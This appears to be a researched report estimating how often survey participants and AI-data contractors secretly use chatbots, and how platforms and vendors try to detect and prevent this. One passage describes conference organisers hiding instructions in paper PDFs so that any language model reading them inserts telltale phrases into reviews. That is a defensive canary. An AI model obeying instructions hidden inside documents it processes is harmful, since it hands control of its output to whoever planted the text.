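In Zhang, Xu and Alvero's survey of Prolific participants, the most common reason for using a language model was needing help to express one's thoughts, rather than speed (Zulkey, 2024, *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*). Many users also said they used one when the instructions were unclear. About a quarter of all participants sometimes used a model for help with writing, and fewer than 10% did so very frequently.

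Interview evidence is similar. Schirra and colleagues interviewed 17 participants in online studies and found that they used models to polish their answers rather than to create them, as Xu and Malkin report. The interviewers did not estimate how common this was among participants in general.

Workers may have given these answers partly because "it helped me find the words" sounds more respectable than "it was quicker", though. The suspected users in the drone survey do not seem to have been just polishing their own writing, because a grammar check would not have made their answers so similar. Most of them were on MTurk, so they may also differ from workers who agree to an interview.

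Participants who never used a model mostly cited concerns about authenticity and validity. Janet Xu, who helped run the Prolific survey, told Zulkey that many of them answered in a moral tone, treating AI use as cheating or as a disservice to the research. These moral objections, which the incentive calculation leaves out, could help explain why most of the Prolific workers in 2023 seem to have written their summaries themselves, even though a chatbot would have been quicker and nobody had forbidden it.

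Habit is another explanation. Veselovsky and colleagues found that workers who often used language models in daily life were 18.7 percentage points more likely to use one for the summary. Age mattered less. The estimated probability fell by 0.18 points with each year of age, so a 60-year-old would be about 7 points less likely to use a model than a 20-year-old.

In the survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, participants who were newer to Prolific, male, Black, Republican or college-educated were more likely to report using a model. Newcomers have less of a reputation to lose, which could explain their higher reported use, but they may also know the rules less well. Because the data are self-reported, some groups may just have been more willing to admit using a model.

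How much workers use generative AI seems to depend more on the platform than on the year. *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research* (Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher, 2024) surveyed workers on MTurk, Prolific and Clickworker at two points in time. Reported use did not change between the two surveys, but MTurk workers reported using generative AI much more often than workers on the other two platforms. Most respondents said they usually worked on surveys.

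Some people use a model to get into a better-paid study. *Chatbots in Disguise* (Singh, Garofalo and colleagues, 2025) describes paid interviews about using chatbots for mental health, in which several participants gave vague answers full of psychological jargon. After nearly 25 minutes, the interviewers promised one man that he would be paid either way, and he admitted that he hardly used chatbots for that purpose. He explained that people like him give ChatGPT the recruitment notice, ask it to act as the kind of person the researchers want, and rehearse the resulting questions and answers. Some read the script aloud from the screen, so even a live interview does not guarantee unaided answers. This preparation takes extra time, but such studies pay far more than ordinary online tasks.

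### Why contractors on hourly pay differ

A contractor on a plain hourly wage gains nothing by finishing a task early, because the next one pays the same. But many contractors lose pay if they overrun a task's time limit, so the limit works much like a quota. A language specialist told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier's one-hour tasks are mostly too hard to finish in an hour.

One American teacher had spent two hours reworking a document when the system flagged two faults. She fixed one but could not find the other, and she risked losing the pay for the whole task if time ran out. At $15 an hour, she would lose $30. If a chatbot could find the fault and she had $500 of future earnings at stake, the chance of getting caught would have to exceed 6% to deter her, which is 40 times the figure for the $1 summary. AlgorithmWatch does not report that she or any other interviewee used a chatbot, so the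 example shows only a reason to use one.

Short and uncertain contracts weaken the deterrent against using language models because contractors have less future pay to lose. A contractor who expects only two more eight-hour days on a project at $15 an hour would lose $240, unless the vendor would also have given her later work. According to HuffPost Greece, "Alice", one of the contractors who spoke to *New Scientist*, said that companies wanting good data should offer good contracts, but that they instead pay struggling people starvation wages and drop them without warning when a project ends.

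Outlier contractors told AlgorithmWatch of long periods with no tasks, and of people who stayed up all night to grab new ones. When work is that scarce, workers benefit more from finishing tasks quickly while they last, and they have less future income to lose by breaking the rules. Apparently arbitrary suspensions have a similar effect, because workers who expect to lose their accounts anyway have less reason to obey the rules. One contractor in India had earned $20 to $30 when Outlier suspended the account for an unspecified breach of policy and paid nothing.

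Fear of removal can also lead contractors to use chatbots. "Carol", another of the *New Scientist* sources, first used a model to check her work because she feared removal. Suppose such a check lowers her risk of removal for errors from 2% to 1% but adds a 0.5% risk of removal for using AI. Her job is then safer if she uses the chatbot, and a vendor that becomes stricter about errors gives her more reason to use it.

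Boredom and fatigue play a part too. The dismissed contractor who spoke to Cox had "needed a little boost", didn't enjoy the work and didn't feel it contributed to society. The account is believable because rating chatbot answers all day is repetitive, though people who have just lost a job over something tend to explain their conduct in a favorable light.

These reasons come from a few people who chose to talk to reporters, and they may not apply to the best-paid specialists. A physicist earning $170 an hour is unlikely to use a language model because of low pay. Fear of removal could be a stronger motive, because she has more to lose.

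### Which tasks invite it

The evidence that workers use language models is strongest for long writing tasks, and comes from 2023 studies in which workers summarised text. Studies of short open answers on Prolific have generally found lower rates of use, but the studies used different methods. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that researchers still know little about how use varies between types of task.

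On factual questions, the main attraction of a chatbot is a correct answer. A worker who doesn't know the capital of Burkina Faso may risk her payment by guessing, and asking a chatbot may seem to her no different from using a search engine. Some clients would accept this, since 10 of the 120 researchers who described acceptable uses to Velutharambath and colleagues named factual or non-subjective tasks. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues noticed signs of chatbot use on difficult questions, which fits this motive, but they give no rate for factual questions.

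Workers gain almost nothing from copying easy multiple-choice questions into a chatbot, because clicking an answer is quicker. A model built into the browser can remove the need to copy. Veselovsky and colleagues noted in 2023 that some tools could already call a model when the user selected text, and an agent can now fill in the whole form.

The drone survey gives some indirect evidence about whether workers use models on multiple-choice questions. Suspected model users answered six of its nine opinion questions differently from other participants. For example, they were more likely to say they had flown a drone and were more comfortable with a drone capturing their image in a bedroom. Xu and Malkin could not tell whether these answers came from a model or from careless clicking. Careless clicking seems more likely, because the same people also did poorly on the comprehension question.

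Less is known about labelling, where workers assign categories to texts or images. *Crowdsourcing or AI Sourcing* argues that AI use in this work is unavoidable, since professional crowd workers have relied on scripts and other tools for more than a decade. It also warns that workers whose platform forbids AI may fall behind those who can use it, and that clients may not know when a labeller has used AI. The argument is reasonable, but it cites the MTurk summarising study and workers' own reports, and neither measured how often workers use models for labelling.

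Workers seem to have a strong incentive to use language models for comparison ratings, the task that matters most to AI developers. Two answers of 300 words each take nearly two and a half minutes to read at 250 words a minute, before any checking of facts. A chatbot can compare them in seconds. If a worker on piece rates saves two minutes this way, she gains 50 cents at $15 an hour, not far below the saving on a summary. She is probably also less likely to be caught, because she submits a click and no text.

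A rater who cares only about speed can choose at random, as one of Cox's sources did, which is even quicker than using a chatbot. A chatbot becomes attractive when the client checks ratings against known answers. With two options, random choices would pass half of these checks, while a chatbot that is right 80% of the time would pass 80%. The checks may therefore lead some careless raters to use a chatbot instead.

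It is unknown how many workers use language models for comparison tasks. The Kenyan annotator is a single case, and the rates from research platforms do not separate comparisons from other tasks. Some projects require raters to justify their choice in writing, and a detector can examine that text. But a rater who used a model to write the justification may still have chosen the answer herself.

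## Which countermeasures have been tried, and how well do they work?

Researchers have tried to keep language models out of crowd work by asking workers not to use them and by making them harder to use. Veselovsky and colleagues tested both approaches in July 2023, when they repeated their medical summarising task on Prolific. Together, a direct request and a technical obstacle cut estimated use by a little under half.

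### The 2023 prevention experiment

The researchers randomly divided 720 workers into nine groups of about 80 and paid them £10 an hour. Some workers got the usual instructions, which only asked for a high-quality summary. Others read that the researchers wanted human responses and that they should use their own words. The strictest version told workers not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, and warned that the researchers would be monitoring for it. Within each of these conditions, some workers saw the abstract as ordinary text, some saw an image of it, and some worked on a page that blocked copying and pasting. The classifier gave these estimates of model use:

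| Instructions | Ordinary text | Text shown as an image | Copying and pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Told not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

On average, the direct request lowered the estimate by about 6 percentage points, and each obstacle lowered it by 7 or 8. The gentler wording made a difference of about 2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The largest drop was from 27.6% to 15.8%, a 43% reduction.

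The true reduction may be larger, because some of the remaining 15.8% are probably false alarms. In the worst case considered earlier for this team's first Prolific study, the classifier would report 9% even if no one used a model. If that were true here, actual use fell from about 20% to 7%, or by nearly two-thirds.

A client who asks workers not to use AI, and then asks them whether they did, will probably overestimate how well the request worked. Among workers who faced no obstacle, 15.8% admitted using ChatGPT or a similar tool when there was no request, compared with only 3.0% after a direct one. The classifier's estimate of use fell much less, from 27.6% to 24.0%. Many workers who had just ignored the request evidently did not want to say so, even though an admission carried no penalty.

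The obstacles seem to have worked by reducing the time a chatbot saves. In the 2025 version of the article, Veselovsky and colleagues report that workers who admitted using a model finished 21.9% faster than the others. Among workers who faced an obstacle, the difference was not statistically significant by any of their measures of model use. But those groups contained fewer model users, so a moderate saving could have gone undetected.

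The request also led workers to keep 5.8% fewer of the keywords that carried the abstract's essential information. The result was similar when the researchers looked only at summaries they had classified as human-written. They suspect that workers who received the request avoided reusing phrases from the abstract in case it looked like cheating.

These results are more than three years old. The image condition is the most outdated because ChatGPT could not read images at the time. The researchers advise adapting such obstacles as models improve.

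### Asking, warning and promising

CloudResearch reports a much stronger effect on its own platform, Connect, but only when it combined the request with a warning that it would reject AI-assisted work. In that group, it detected AI use by only 1 person in 100. Telling participants not to use ChatGPT or other AI, without the warning, reduced use "somewhat".

That last result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much AI use the warning prevented, because CloudResearch doesn't give the rates in the other two groups. The warning prevented very little if 3% of participants used AI without any instructions, but nearly all AI use if 30% did.

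Before the drone survey, Xu and Malkin showed 50 Prolific participants a separate page that explained that the researchers needed the opinions of real people and asked them to agree to complete the survey without AI. They borrowed the idea of a promise from research in which taking an oath made people less likely to lie. None of the 50 was suspected of using AI, compared with 4 of the 50 who took the same survey without the request.

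The difference could be due to chance. A gap this large would arise about 12% of the time if the request had no effect, even before correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. Only one of the 50 participants in the longer survey was suspected of using AI, although nobody had asked that group to avoid it. When so few people use a model anyway, a study needs hundreds of participants to show that a request reduces use.

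Xu and Malkin still recommend asking participants to avoid AI, because it takes almost no effort and tells them what the researchers expect. The request also deterred some automated agents. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude agent completed the ordinary survey in 17 of 30 runs but refused in all 30 when the survey included the request. Perplexity's agent went from 21 completions to 7, and in all 7 it answered that it could not guarantee to avoid AI. Both agents were commercial products with default settings, so the result may not apply to agents that people have configured to take surveys.

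Velutharambath and colleagues point out that a warning could backfire by giving workers the idea of using a model. Neither experiment on Prolific found a clear sign of this.

### What happened when MTurk workers could not paste

Xu and Malkin tried a stronger measure on MTurk, where they had found far more suspected use. They blocked copying and pasting for 51 workers. They estimated that at least 27.5% of these workers may still have used a model.

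Self-reported AI use barely changed when pasting was blocked. Nineteen of 49 workers said they had used AI when they could paste, and 16 of 51 said so when they could not. Self-report was the only measure the researchers could apply to both groups in the same way. The share of workers they suspected of using AI fell by about two-thirds, from 83.7%, but that earlier figure relied mainly on records of pasting. The block removed those records, so the researchers had to judge the second group by reading its answers and other data. The fall therefore doesn't show how much AI use the block prevented.

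Xu and Malkin also classed 29.4% of the responses as low-quality because the worker had answered an open question with "yes" or "no", or with something irrelevant. One worker wrote "traffic jam" in response to a question about combining people's data. Xu and Malkin conclude that blocking pasting may reduce model use without improving the data, and they advise researchers to allow pasting and record it. They suspect the block would work better on other platforms, but they didn't test it on Prolific because the simple request had already left them with no suspected model users there.

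### Why a request may work on one platform and fail on another

Asking workers not to use a language model only influences those who read the request and would rather comply. Prolific seems to have many such people, since most participants in the survey described by Stanford GSB said they had never used a model for open-ended questions, often out of concern for authenticity. Workers who want to help the research but think of a chatbot as a kind of spellchecker will know not to use one if the instruction is clear.

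The suspected users on MTurk were probably a different kind of worker. Many seem to have paid little attention to the drone survey, and people who don't read the questions are unlikely to read a request either. If one person was running several of the accounts, as the internet addresses suggest, the threat of losing one would also have been weak.

This explanation is plausible but untested. Xu and Malkin never tried the request on MTurk because they expected the platform's other problems to hide any effect. MTurk has since closed, so the experiment is no longer possible there, but the same question arises on any platform its workers have joined.

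The task also matters. On Prolific, the classifier still attributed 24% of the medical summaries to a model after workers were directly asked not to use one, while Xu and Malkin suspected nobody after making their own request. The studies were two years apart and used different methods, but a request is probably easier to follow when an honest answer takes 12 words, as in Xu and Malkin's study. Prolific similarly advises researchers to design studies in which answering authentically is easier than opening ChatGPT.

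### Prolific's authenticity checks

Prolific introduced a check for chatbot use in May 2025 and one for automated agents in February 2026. The chatbot check looks for more than 15 kinds of behaviour, such as pasting and switching tabs, and does not analyse the wording of the answer. According to Prolific's *Authenticity checks*, the chatbot check had 98.7% precision (the share of flagged answers that involved a model) and a 0.6% false positive rate in the company's own tests. A company blog post by Banks (2025), *Balancing transparency and security in authenticity detection*, calls the same 98.7% "accuracy", which normally means the share of all answers that a test classifies correctly.

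Neither figure measures how many model users the check misses. The precision of 98.7% also applies only where model use is as common as it was in the test. If both of Prolific's figures come from the same test, at least 31% of the answers in it must have involved a model. Suppose that only 5% of 1,000 answers in a real study involve a model, and that the check catches 80% of those. It will correctly flag 40 answers and wrongly flag about 6, so about one flag in eight will be a mistake. If the true rate is 1%, it will correctly flag 8 and wrongly flag about 6.

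Even a low error rate can affect many regular participants. Someone who takes seven studies a day completes about 200 in a month. If every study used the check and its errors were random, an honest participant would have a 70% chance of at least one wrong flag over that month. A single flag brings only a warning, but someone who habitually drafts answers in a word processor may get flagged repeatedly.

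The check also doesn't suit every task. It works only on free text, and Prolific tells researchers not to use it for very short answers. Prolific's *Introducing authenticity checks* says the check will "unfairly flag" participants who need to consult outside sources. Yet on AI Task Builder, the company's tool for AI data tasks, both checks are on by default for every study. The check could therefore flag workers who are properly looking up claims to find factual errors in a chatbot's answer.

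The agent check also covers multiple-choice questions. It caught all 125 agent-completed surveys in Prolific's trial, but these came from only five agents (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and one built by Prolific), so the result is weaker evidence of how well the check detects other agents. Prolific advises against using it in studies that require accessibility tools, which suggests that it might flag disabled participants who rely on such tools as bots.

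All these figures come from Prolific, which sells the service. Outside researchers cannot test the checker, an objection Westwood raised with Retraction Watch. Prolific has a legitimate reason to keep its methods secret, but it could let outsiders submit answers known to come from a person or a language model and count how many are flagged, without telling them how the check works.

### How vendors enforce their bans

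Data vendors can punish contractors more severely than survey researchers can, because a contractor may lose months of work. Mercor says it removes anyone who breaks its contractual ban on language models, and Outlier has reportedly taken random screenshots of contractors' desktops. No published figures show how much model use either measure prevents.

On the OpenAI projects that Cox investigated, human reviewers decide whether a contractor has used AI. Their instructions forbid GPTZero and all other detectors on the grounds that detectors are unreliable. Reviewers are told to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue", and not to tell the contractor why they suspect AI.

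The ban on detectors is defensible. GPTZero made few mistakes on long passages in recent tests, but a contractor's critique may be only a few sentences long, and a reviewer who sees a high-confidence score may rely on it instead of her own judgment. Considering several signs together is also sensible because any one can have an innocent explanation.

However, the instructions replace a tool whose errors researchers have measured, and nobody has published how often the reviewers who take its place are wrong. In the experiment with nine readers, only the people who often wrote with language models were accurate, and reviewers who are not allowed to use AI at work might lack that experience. A vendor could measure how often its reviewers wrongly reject human writing by giving them some submissions that people wrote under supervision and counting the rejections.

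If reviewers tell contractors exactly what looked suspicious, dishonest ones learn what to avoid. But keeping the reasons secret makes mistakes harder to correct, because an honest contractor who hears only that her work seems inauthentic can't explain that she always writes that way. Letting her appeal to a second reviewer, who sees the evidence but not the first verdict, would protect her without revealing the signs to everyone.

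### Surveillance and wrongful bans

Vendors do ban contractors by mistake. Internal Scale AI files that Business Insider found in 2025 included a list of nearly 1,000 contractors whom the company had "mistakenly banned". Scale also bans people for other offences, so the list does not show how many of them it had suspected of using a language model. An error rate cannot be calculated without the total number of bans, and the list includes only the mistakes that Scale noticed.

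A contractor who is wrongly banned earns nothing until the vendor corrects the mistake, and may not be paid for finished work. The vendor loses little if other applicants are waiting, so it has more incentive to remove cheats than to avoid banning honest workers. Researchers who reject survey answers face a similar imbalance on a smaller scale. Xu and Malkin avoided it by paying every participant, including those they suspected of using a chatbot.

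Monitoring affects even people who never break the rules. A random screenshot of a home computer can show private messages or a bank statement. Records of pasting are less intrusive, especially if they leave out the pasted text. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* tells researchers to log only how participants enter text, such as by typing or pasting, and never sensitive content. It adds that methods based on IP addresses need careful review under EU data protection rules.

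Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort for surveys. They also propose that platforms offer locked-down browsers like those some universities use for exams. Either would make cheating harder, but would probably also put off honest participants who value their privacy, and losing them would introduce a new source of bias.

### What researchers do in practice

In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 41 researchers had expected workers to use language models and then noticed them doing so. Of these, 31 had taken precautions. Twenty-one had warned workers about language models, 19 had used attention checks, 10 had disabled copying and pasting, and 6 had added CAPTCHAs. Of the ten who had taken no precautions, five had not known what to do.

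All 31 researchers had found model-written answers despite their precautions, but the figures include only researchers who noticed model use. Anyone whose precautions worked completely is missing, so the figures don't show that precautions are useless.

When they found such answers, 56.8% of the 44 researchers excluded them from the data, 27.3% kept them with a label, 25% set them aside for separate analysis, and 13.6% kept them without any special treatment. Researchers could choose more than one option. Many rejected the work or blocked the worker, but 29.5% took no action against anyone.

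Not penalizing the worker is often reasonable. Most of these researchers relied on style or speed, which is enough evidence to exclude an answer from an analysis but not to withhold someone's pay. Excluding answers can also distort the results if the method wrongly removes people who write in a certain way. Velutharambath and colleagues advise researchers to publish their criteria and to run the analysis with and without the suspect answers. If the conclusion stays the same, it matters much less whether every exclusion was correct.

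But if researchers don't act on their suspicions, the platform doesn't learn about them. Xu and Malkin complain that Prolific makes researchers report suspected users through its support portal and has complicated rules about rejecting work, which they think leads to under-reporting. It would help if researchers could report a user without triggering an immediate penalty, because a platform can compare many clients' suspicions about one account before it acts.

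### Better pay, supervision and permitted use

None of these experiments tested the effect of pay. The EPFL team paid Prolific workers £9 an hour in its first study and £10 in its second, and estimated use was lower in the second, but the difference could be due to chance and the studies were three weeks apart. A general rise in pay should barely change the incentive to use a chatbot. An hourly wage with no penalty for taking longer than expected looks more promising, although workers may still want to save effort.

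In-person supervision is probably the most effective measure. Xu and Malkin did not see students browsing other websites during an in-person pilot survey, though online participants often did. One respondent to Velutharambath and colleagues preferred a small in-house group whose answers could be checked at random. But requiring people to come to a laboratory or office limits who can take part. Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, told Retraction Watch that going back to in-person interviews alone would be "extremely regressive", because those samples tend to be less diverse. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the objection is sound for a study that needs people from all over a country. It is weaker for a project that needs 20 doctors to judge medical answers and already pays them well.

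Clients can also permit some uses and ask workers to disclose them. Prolific says that AI assistance may be acceptable if it is transparent and fits the researcher's goals. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend giving workers examples of what is and isn't allowed, then recording which tool they used, what it did and how much they relied on it. Researchers can then check whether the results vary with how much help workers had.

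This would suit the Brazilian nurse who judges medical answers herself and has a chatbot translate her reasons. She could submit her Portuguese draft with the English version so a reviewer could check that the translation kept her meaning. Under a ban, she would have to either write slowly in English or hide her use of the chatbot.

However, disclosure depends on honesty, and most of the workers who showed the strongest signs of using a model in the 2023 experiment did not admit it. More workers would presumably admit to a use that the client had allowed in advance. But workers who let a model make the whole judgement could describe this as grammar help, so a client who permits editing still needs a way to check that the worker made the judgement.

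## How common is the practice likely to be today?

Participants on well-screened research platforms probably use a language model for 2% to 10% of their short written answers, against the client's wishes or without the client's knowledge. A reasonable guess for the written work that contractors submit to data vendors is 5% to 25%. Measurements support the platform range, but the vendor range is an inference because nobody has published a rate for any vendor, and the true figure could easily fall outside that range.

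| Where | Task | Submissions made with a model | Basis | Chance that the range is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk in its last year | Short written answers | 30% to 85% | Measured | 75% |
| MTurk in its last year | Ratings and multiple choice | 5% to 55% | Inferred | 60% |
| Screened research platforms | Short written answers | 2% to 10% | Measured | 75% |
| Screened research platforms | Long written tasks | 10% to 35% | Measured in 2023, inferred for today | 60% |
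| Screened research platforms | Ratings and multiple choice | 0.5% to 5% | Inferred | 65% |
| Data vendors | Writing | 5% to 25% | Inferred | 55% |
| Data vendors | Rating | 2% to 30% | Inferred | 50% |

The chances in the last column are judgements, not calculated intervals. Every range includes all unsanctioned use, even polishing and translation, so rates of delegation are lower.

### Research platforms

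MTurk has closed, so its figures describe a workforce that has dispersed. The top of the range for written answers is the 84% of accounts that Xu and Malkin suspected in the summer of 2025. The bottom is close to their minimum estimate of 27.5% for workers who could not paste, because much of the pasted text may have come from scripts or stock answers rather than language models.

Some of these workers were probably experienced at getting around controls. When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting, 13.7% of the responses had no keystroke data, which was never missing in their other groups. They suspect that these participants altered or disabled the code on the survey page.

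The drone survey gives only a rough upper limit on chatbot use for multiple-choice questions on MTurk. Of the 84% of accounts suspected of using a chatbot, a third failed the survey's comprehension question, so they presumably did not ask one. That leaves at most about 55% of all accounts. The true figure is probably much lower, because people can answer an easy question correctly without a chatbot.

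Of the 100 Prolific participants they had not asked to avoid AI, Xu and Malkin suspected 5 of using it. This fits Sehgal and colleagues' finding that regular ChatGPT users used it for 1% of all their submissions. If a quarter of submissions were to studies that asked for writing, and participants used a model for 5% of those, writing studies alone would bring the rate to 1.25% of all submissions.

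Model use on long written tasks is harder to estimate because the measurements date from 2023, when about a third of the medical summaries came from a model. Prolific has since added checks for chatbot use, and clients can forbid it, so the low end of the estimate is 10%.

The 1% figure from Sehgal and colleagues includes studies made up entirely of multiple-choice questions. Counting other chatbots might double it to 2%, but writing tasks probably account for a disproportionate share of that use. Use on easy closed questions is therefore likely to be below 2%. The range goes up to 5% because use may be higher on harder rating tasks, such as comparing two long chatbot answers.

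These ranges don't cover every research platform. Chen, Urminsky and colleagues tested for AI on seven platforms and found that the share of participants who failed ranged from 6% to 41%, depending on the platform. A client who recruits from a platform with poor screening should therefore expect rates above these ranges.

### Applying platform rates to vendors

The closest measured case to vendor work is the 2023 summarising task on Prolific that explicitly banned AI. Estimated use was 24%, or 16% when the page also made copying difficult. If false alarms were as common as they could have been, the true rates were about 17% and 7%. If these results carry over to vendors, contractors would be using language models on 7% to 24% of long written items.

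Vendors' tasks can take an hour, compared with four minutes on Prolific, so a chatbot can save far more time on each one. Hourly pay should reduce the temptation to use one, but some clients undo that effect. A communications expert whom Bianet calls Victoria was hired for a leading AI laboratory's project. The client soon sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over.

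Vendors can also watch contractors more closely. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report by Katherine Bindley, reproduced in *The Newest Gig Economy* (JL, 2026). In the same report, a company spokeswoman said that some contractors had been caught doing this. Mercor also says it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants, which suggests careful selection. But an entrance test doesn't help if the person who passed it sells the account, as happens on Outlier. Nobody has measured how much any of these differences matters, so the platform rates can only suggest a plausible range.

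Experts do break such rules, as a case from academic publishing shows. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) asks researchers to review each other's papers without pay. In 2026 it barred some of them from using language models, and all of these reviewers had chosen that policy or said they would accept it. The organisers hid instructions in each paper's PDF for any language model to include two particular phrases in the review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method caught 506 of these reviewers, who had written 795 reviews with a model's help.

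Those 795 reviews were about 1% of the conference's total, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use a model. The organisers don't say what share of reviews were written under the ban. If it was half, the rate among them was about 2%, and if it was a quarter, the rate was about 4%.

Either figure is a minimum, because the trap only worked on reviewers who gave a chatbot the PDF and copied its answer without removing the phrases. Agarwal and colleagues say it may catch only "the most egregious and careless uses". The rate for long written work at vendors is therefore unlikely to be much below 5%, even among well-qualified people who have agreed to a ban. However, reviewers aren't paid, so they may put less effort into the work than a contractor earning $150 an hour.

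### Working back from dismissals

If a vendor knew what share of its contractors it had removed for using a model, it could estimate how many others were doing the same. Let *u* be the share of contractors who use a model, *d* the share of those users whom the vendor catches and removes, and *f* the share of all contractors removed for it. Then *f* = *u* × *d*, so

**share of users = share removed / share of users caught** (*u* = *f* / *d*)

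Suppose a vendor removes 2% of its contractors for using a model. If it catches half of those who use one, the actual share is 4%, and if it catches a tenth, the share is 20%.

The 2% is invented, because no vendor has published the figure and the contractor who told Cox that "tons" of people had been caught gave no number. If the vendor removes 0.5%, the same catch rates imply that between 1% and 5% of workers use language models. If it removes 5%, the range is 10% to 50%. A vendor could apply this calculation to its own records, but for now it adds almost no evidence about the true rate.

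Even a vendor with good records would have trouble with *d*, because its software may not detect a contractor using a chatbot on a phone. Ailie Murray, an employment lawyer, describes the same difficulty for ordinary employers in Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026).

Contractors who use a model more often are also more likely to be caught. If each use carries a 1% risk of removal, a contractor who uses a model 100 times has a 63% chance of being removed, while one who uses it five times has a 5% chance. Vendors therefore remove a large share of the heavy users and almost none of the occasional ones. A vendor that applied the heavy users' catch rate to everyone would badly underestimate how many people had ever used a model, although its estimate of how many submissions involved one might be close.

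Wrongful removals, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If a quarter of the people removed had written everything themselves, the range in the example falls from 4% to 20% down to 3% to 15%.

### Comparing contractors with other workers

Surveys of ordinary employees vary widely in how many people they find using chatbots at work against the rules or without telling anyone. Deloitte surveyed 25,000 UK workers and found that 63% had used AI tools at work. Almost one in ten had used a tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of, according to Claims Journal.

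ITPro's *Workers are so keen on using AI at work* reports that a larger group in the same survey, 31%, hadn't told their employer. TechRadar's *‘Spend time humanizing the output... then shut up’* specifies that this is 31% of people who use generative AI, or about 20% of all workers (31% of 63%).

A survey of 2,000 UK workers for Imperial College London found that younger workers were more likely to use AI without their employer's knowledge. The rate was 29% in Generation Z, 18% among millennials, 11% in Generation X and 6% among baby boomers, according to CDR's *Nejdřív se báli říct „nevím“* (2026). A vendor with many recent graduates might therefore have a higher rate than one that recruits senior doctors and lawyers.

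Other surveys give much higher figures. Lenovo surveyed 6,000 employees of large organisations in 12 countries and found that up to a third used AI without oversight from their IT department (HCAMag, *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*). A survey for the software company PagerDuty covered 1,250 office professionals at companies with revenue of at least $500 million (Janke, 2026, on PagerDuty's website). Two-thirds of them admitted to secretly using banned AI tools (Udinmwen, 2026, *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*).

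PagerDuty's figure is about seven times Deloitte's. Large companies are more likely to have formal bans, so more of their employees can break one, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The wording of the questions probably matters too. Companies that sell software for managing IT also benefit when unauthorised AI looks like a big problem.

One figure doesn't depend on people's answers. Cyberhaven, a data security firm that tracks how data moves through hundreds of companies, found that a third of employees used AI through personal accounts. But an employee using a personal account may well have had their manager's permission.

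All of these surveys could overstate how common the practice is among contractors. Deloitte's respondents mostly used AI to search for information, draft emails and summarise documents. Employers often ban a chatbot because it might leak confidential data, and they may be happy for staff to use an approved one for the same tasks. A data contractor's client objects to using a model for the work itself, which gives the contractor a stronger reason to obey the rule.

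The surveys could also understate how common the practice is. Some people won't admit to breaking a rule, even in an anonymous survey. Contractors work alone at home on text they can paste into a chatbot, while a nurse or shop assistant in Deloitte's sample may have few tasks a chatbot could do. Contractors also work with these models every day and know what the models do well.

Deloitte's figure of one in ten is the most useful comparison because those workers knew or suspected that their employer would object. It is a sensible lower limit for the share of contractors who use a model against the rules at least once in a given month. The upper limit used here is 50%, which is between the one-third that Lenovo and Cyberhaven found and the two-thirds that PagerDuty found. There is perhaps a 55% chance that the true share is between 10% and 50%.

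### How many people and submissions?

Mercor says that around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to an excerpt on the blog beSpacific. It hired more than 30,000 contractors in all of 2025, according to the report reproduced by JL. If 10% to 50% of these weekly workers used a model against the rules in a given month, that would be between 3,000 and 15,000 people.

The whole industry's workforce is harder to estimate. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 graduates, and its subsidiary Outlier more than 900,000 registered experts, but both figures may include people who signed up once and never worked again. If a tenth of Scale's 700,000 are active in a given month, which is a guess, Scale and Mercor together have about 100,000 active contractors, and between 10,000 and 50,000 of them use a model. This total excludes Surge AI, Turing and many smaller vendors.

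Converting the share of people who use a model into a share of submissions also requires knowing how often they use it. At ICML, the trap caught only 51 of the 506 reviewers on more than half of their reviews, so occasional use may be typical, although the trap would have missed many reviews by the same people. If a quarter of contractors use a model for a third of their tasks, and everyone completes the same number of tasks, the submission-level rate is about 8%. If the users complete twice as many tasks as other contractors, it rises to about 13%. Both rates are within the 5% to 25% range for writing.

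The range for rating work is wider in both directions. The rate could be very low if contractors in a hurry click at random instead of using a chatbot, or high if contractors who are careful with their written work see little risk in using one for ratings. No study or leaked document provides a number that would narrow this range.

Delegation is even less common. If half of the use on written tasks were delegation, chatbots would write 2.5% to 12.5% of contractors' written work. No source gives the actual fraction, which could be a quarter or nine-tenths.

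### Has use grown since 2023?

There are good reasons to expect that the practice has grown since 2023. Chatbots now handle many expert tasks they failed then, and they can read images and files. People are also more used to them, and almost half of UK workers now use generative AI at least weekly, according to Claims Journal. In 2023, Prolific workers who often used language models in daily life were about 19 percentage points more likely to use one for a summary. If the share of frequent users has since risen by 30 points and the link still holds, this alone would add nearly 6 points to the rate of use on a similar task.

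Sehgal and colleagues detected no growth in language model use on Prolific over two and a half years. Better screening may have offset an increase. Participants may also have learned that a chatbot saves little time on a 12-word answer.

At vendors, dismissals remove some of the heaviest chatbot users and presumably deter others from using chatbots. The move towards expert work should also reduce use, because AI companies often want tasks that their current models get wrong, and a contractor who asks a chatbot to solve such a task is likely to submit a wrong answer. But a physicist can spot and correct the mistake, so she can use a chatbot for most of the work and still pass review. She takes less of a risk than contractors in 2023 who could not judge the output.

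Language model use has probably stayed about level on screened research platforms. At vendors it has more likely risen than fallen, especially for ratings, because a current chatbot will agree with a careful expert more often than a 2023 one did. The conclusion about vendors is weak because there is no 2023 vendor rate to compare with.

### Who is behind the accounts?

The vendor estimate depends most on how many contractors resemble the suspected users on MTurk. Suppose ordinary contractors use a model on 5% of written tasks, like Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants, while people who run several accounts or have bought an account use a model on 80%.

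| Share of accounts that resemble MTurk's | Written submissions made with a model |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42.5% |

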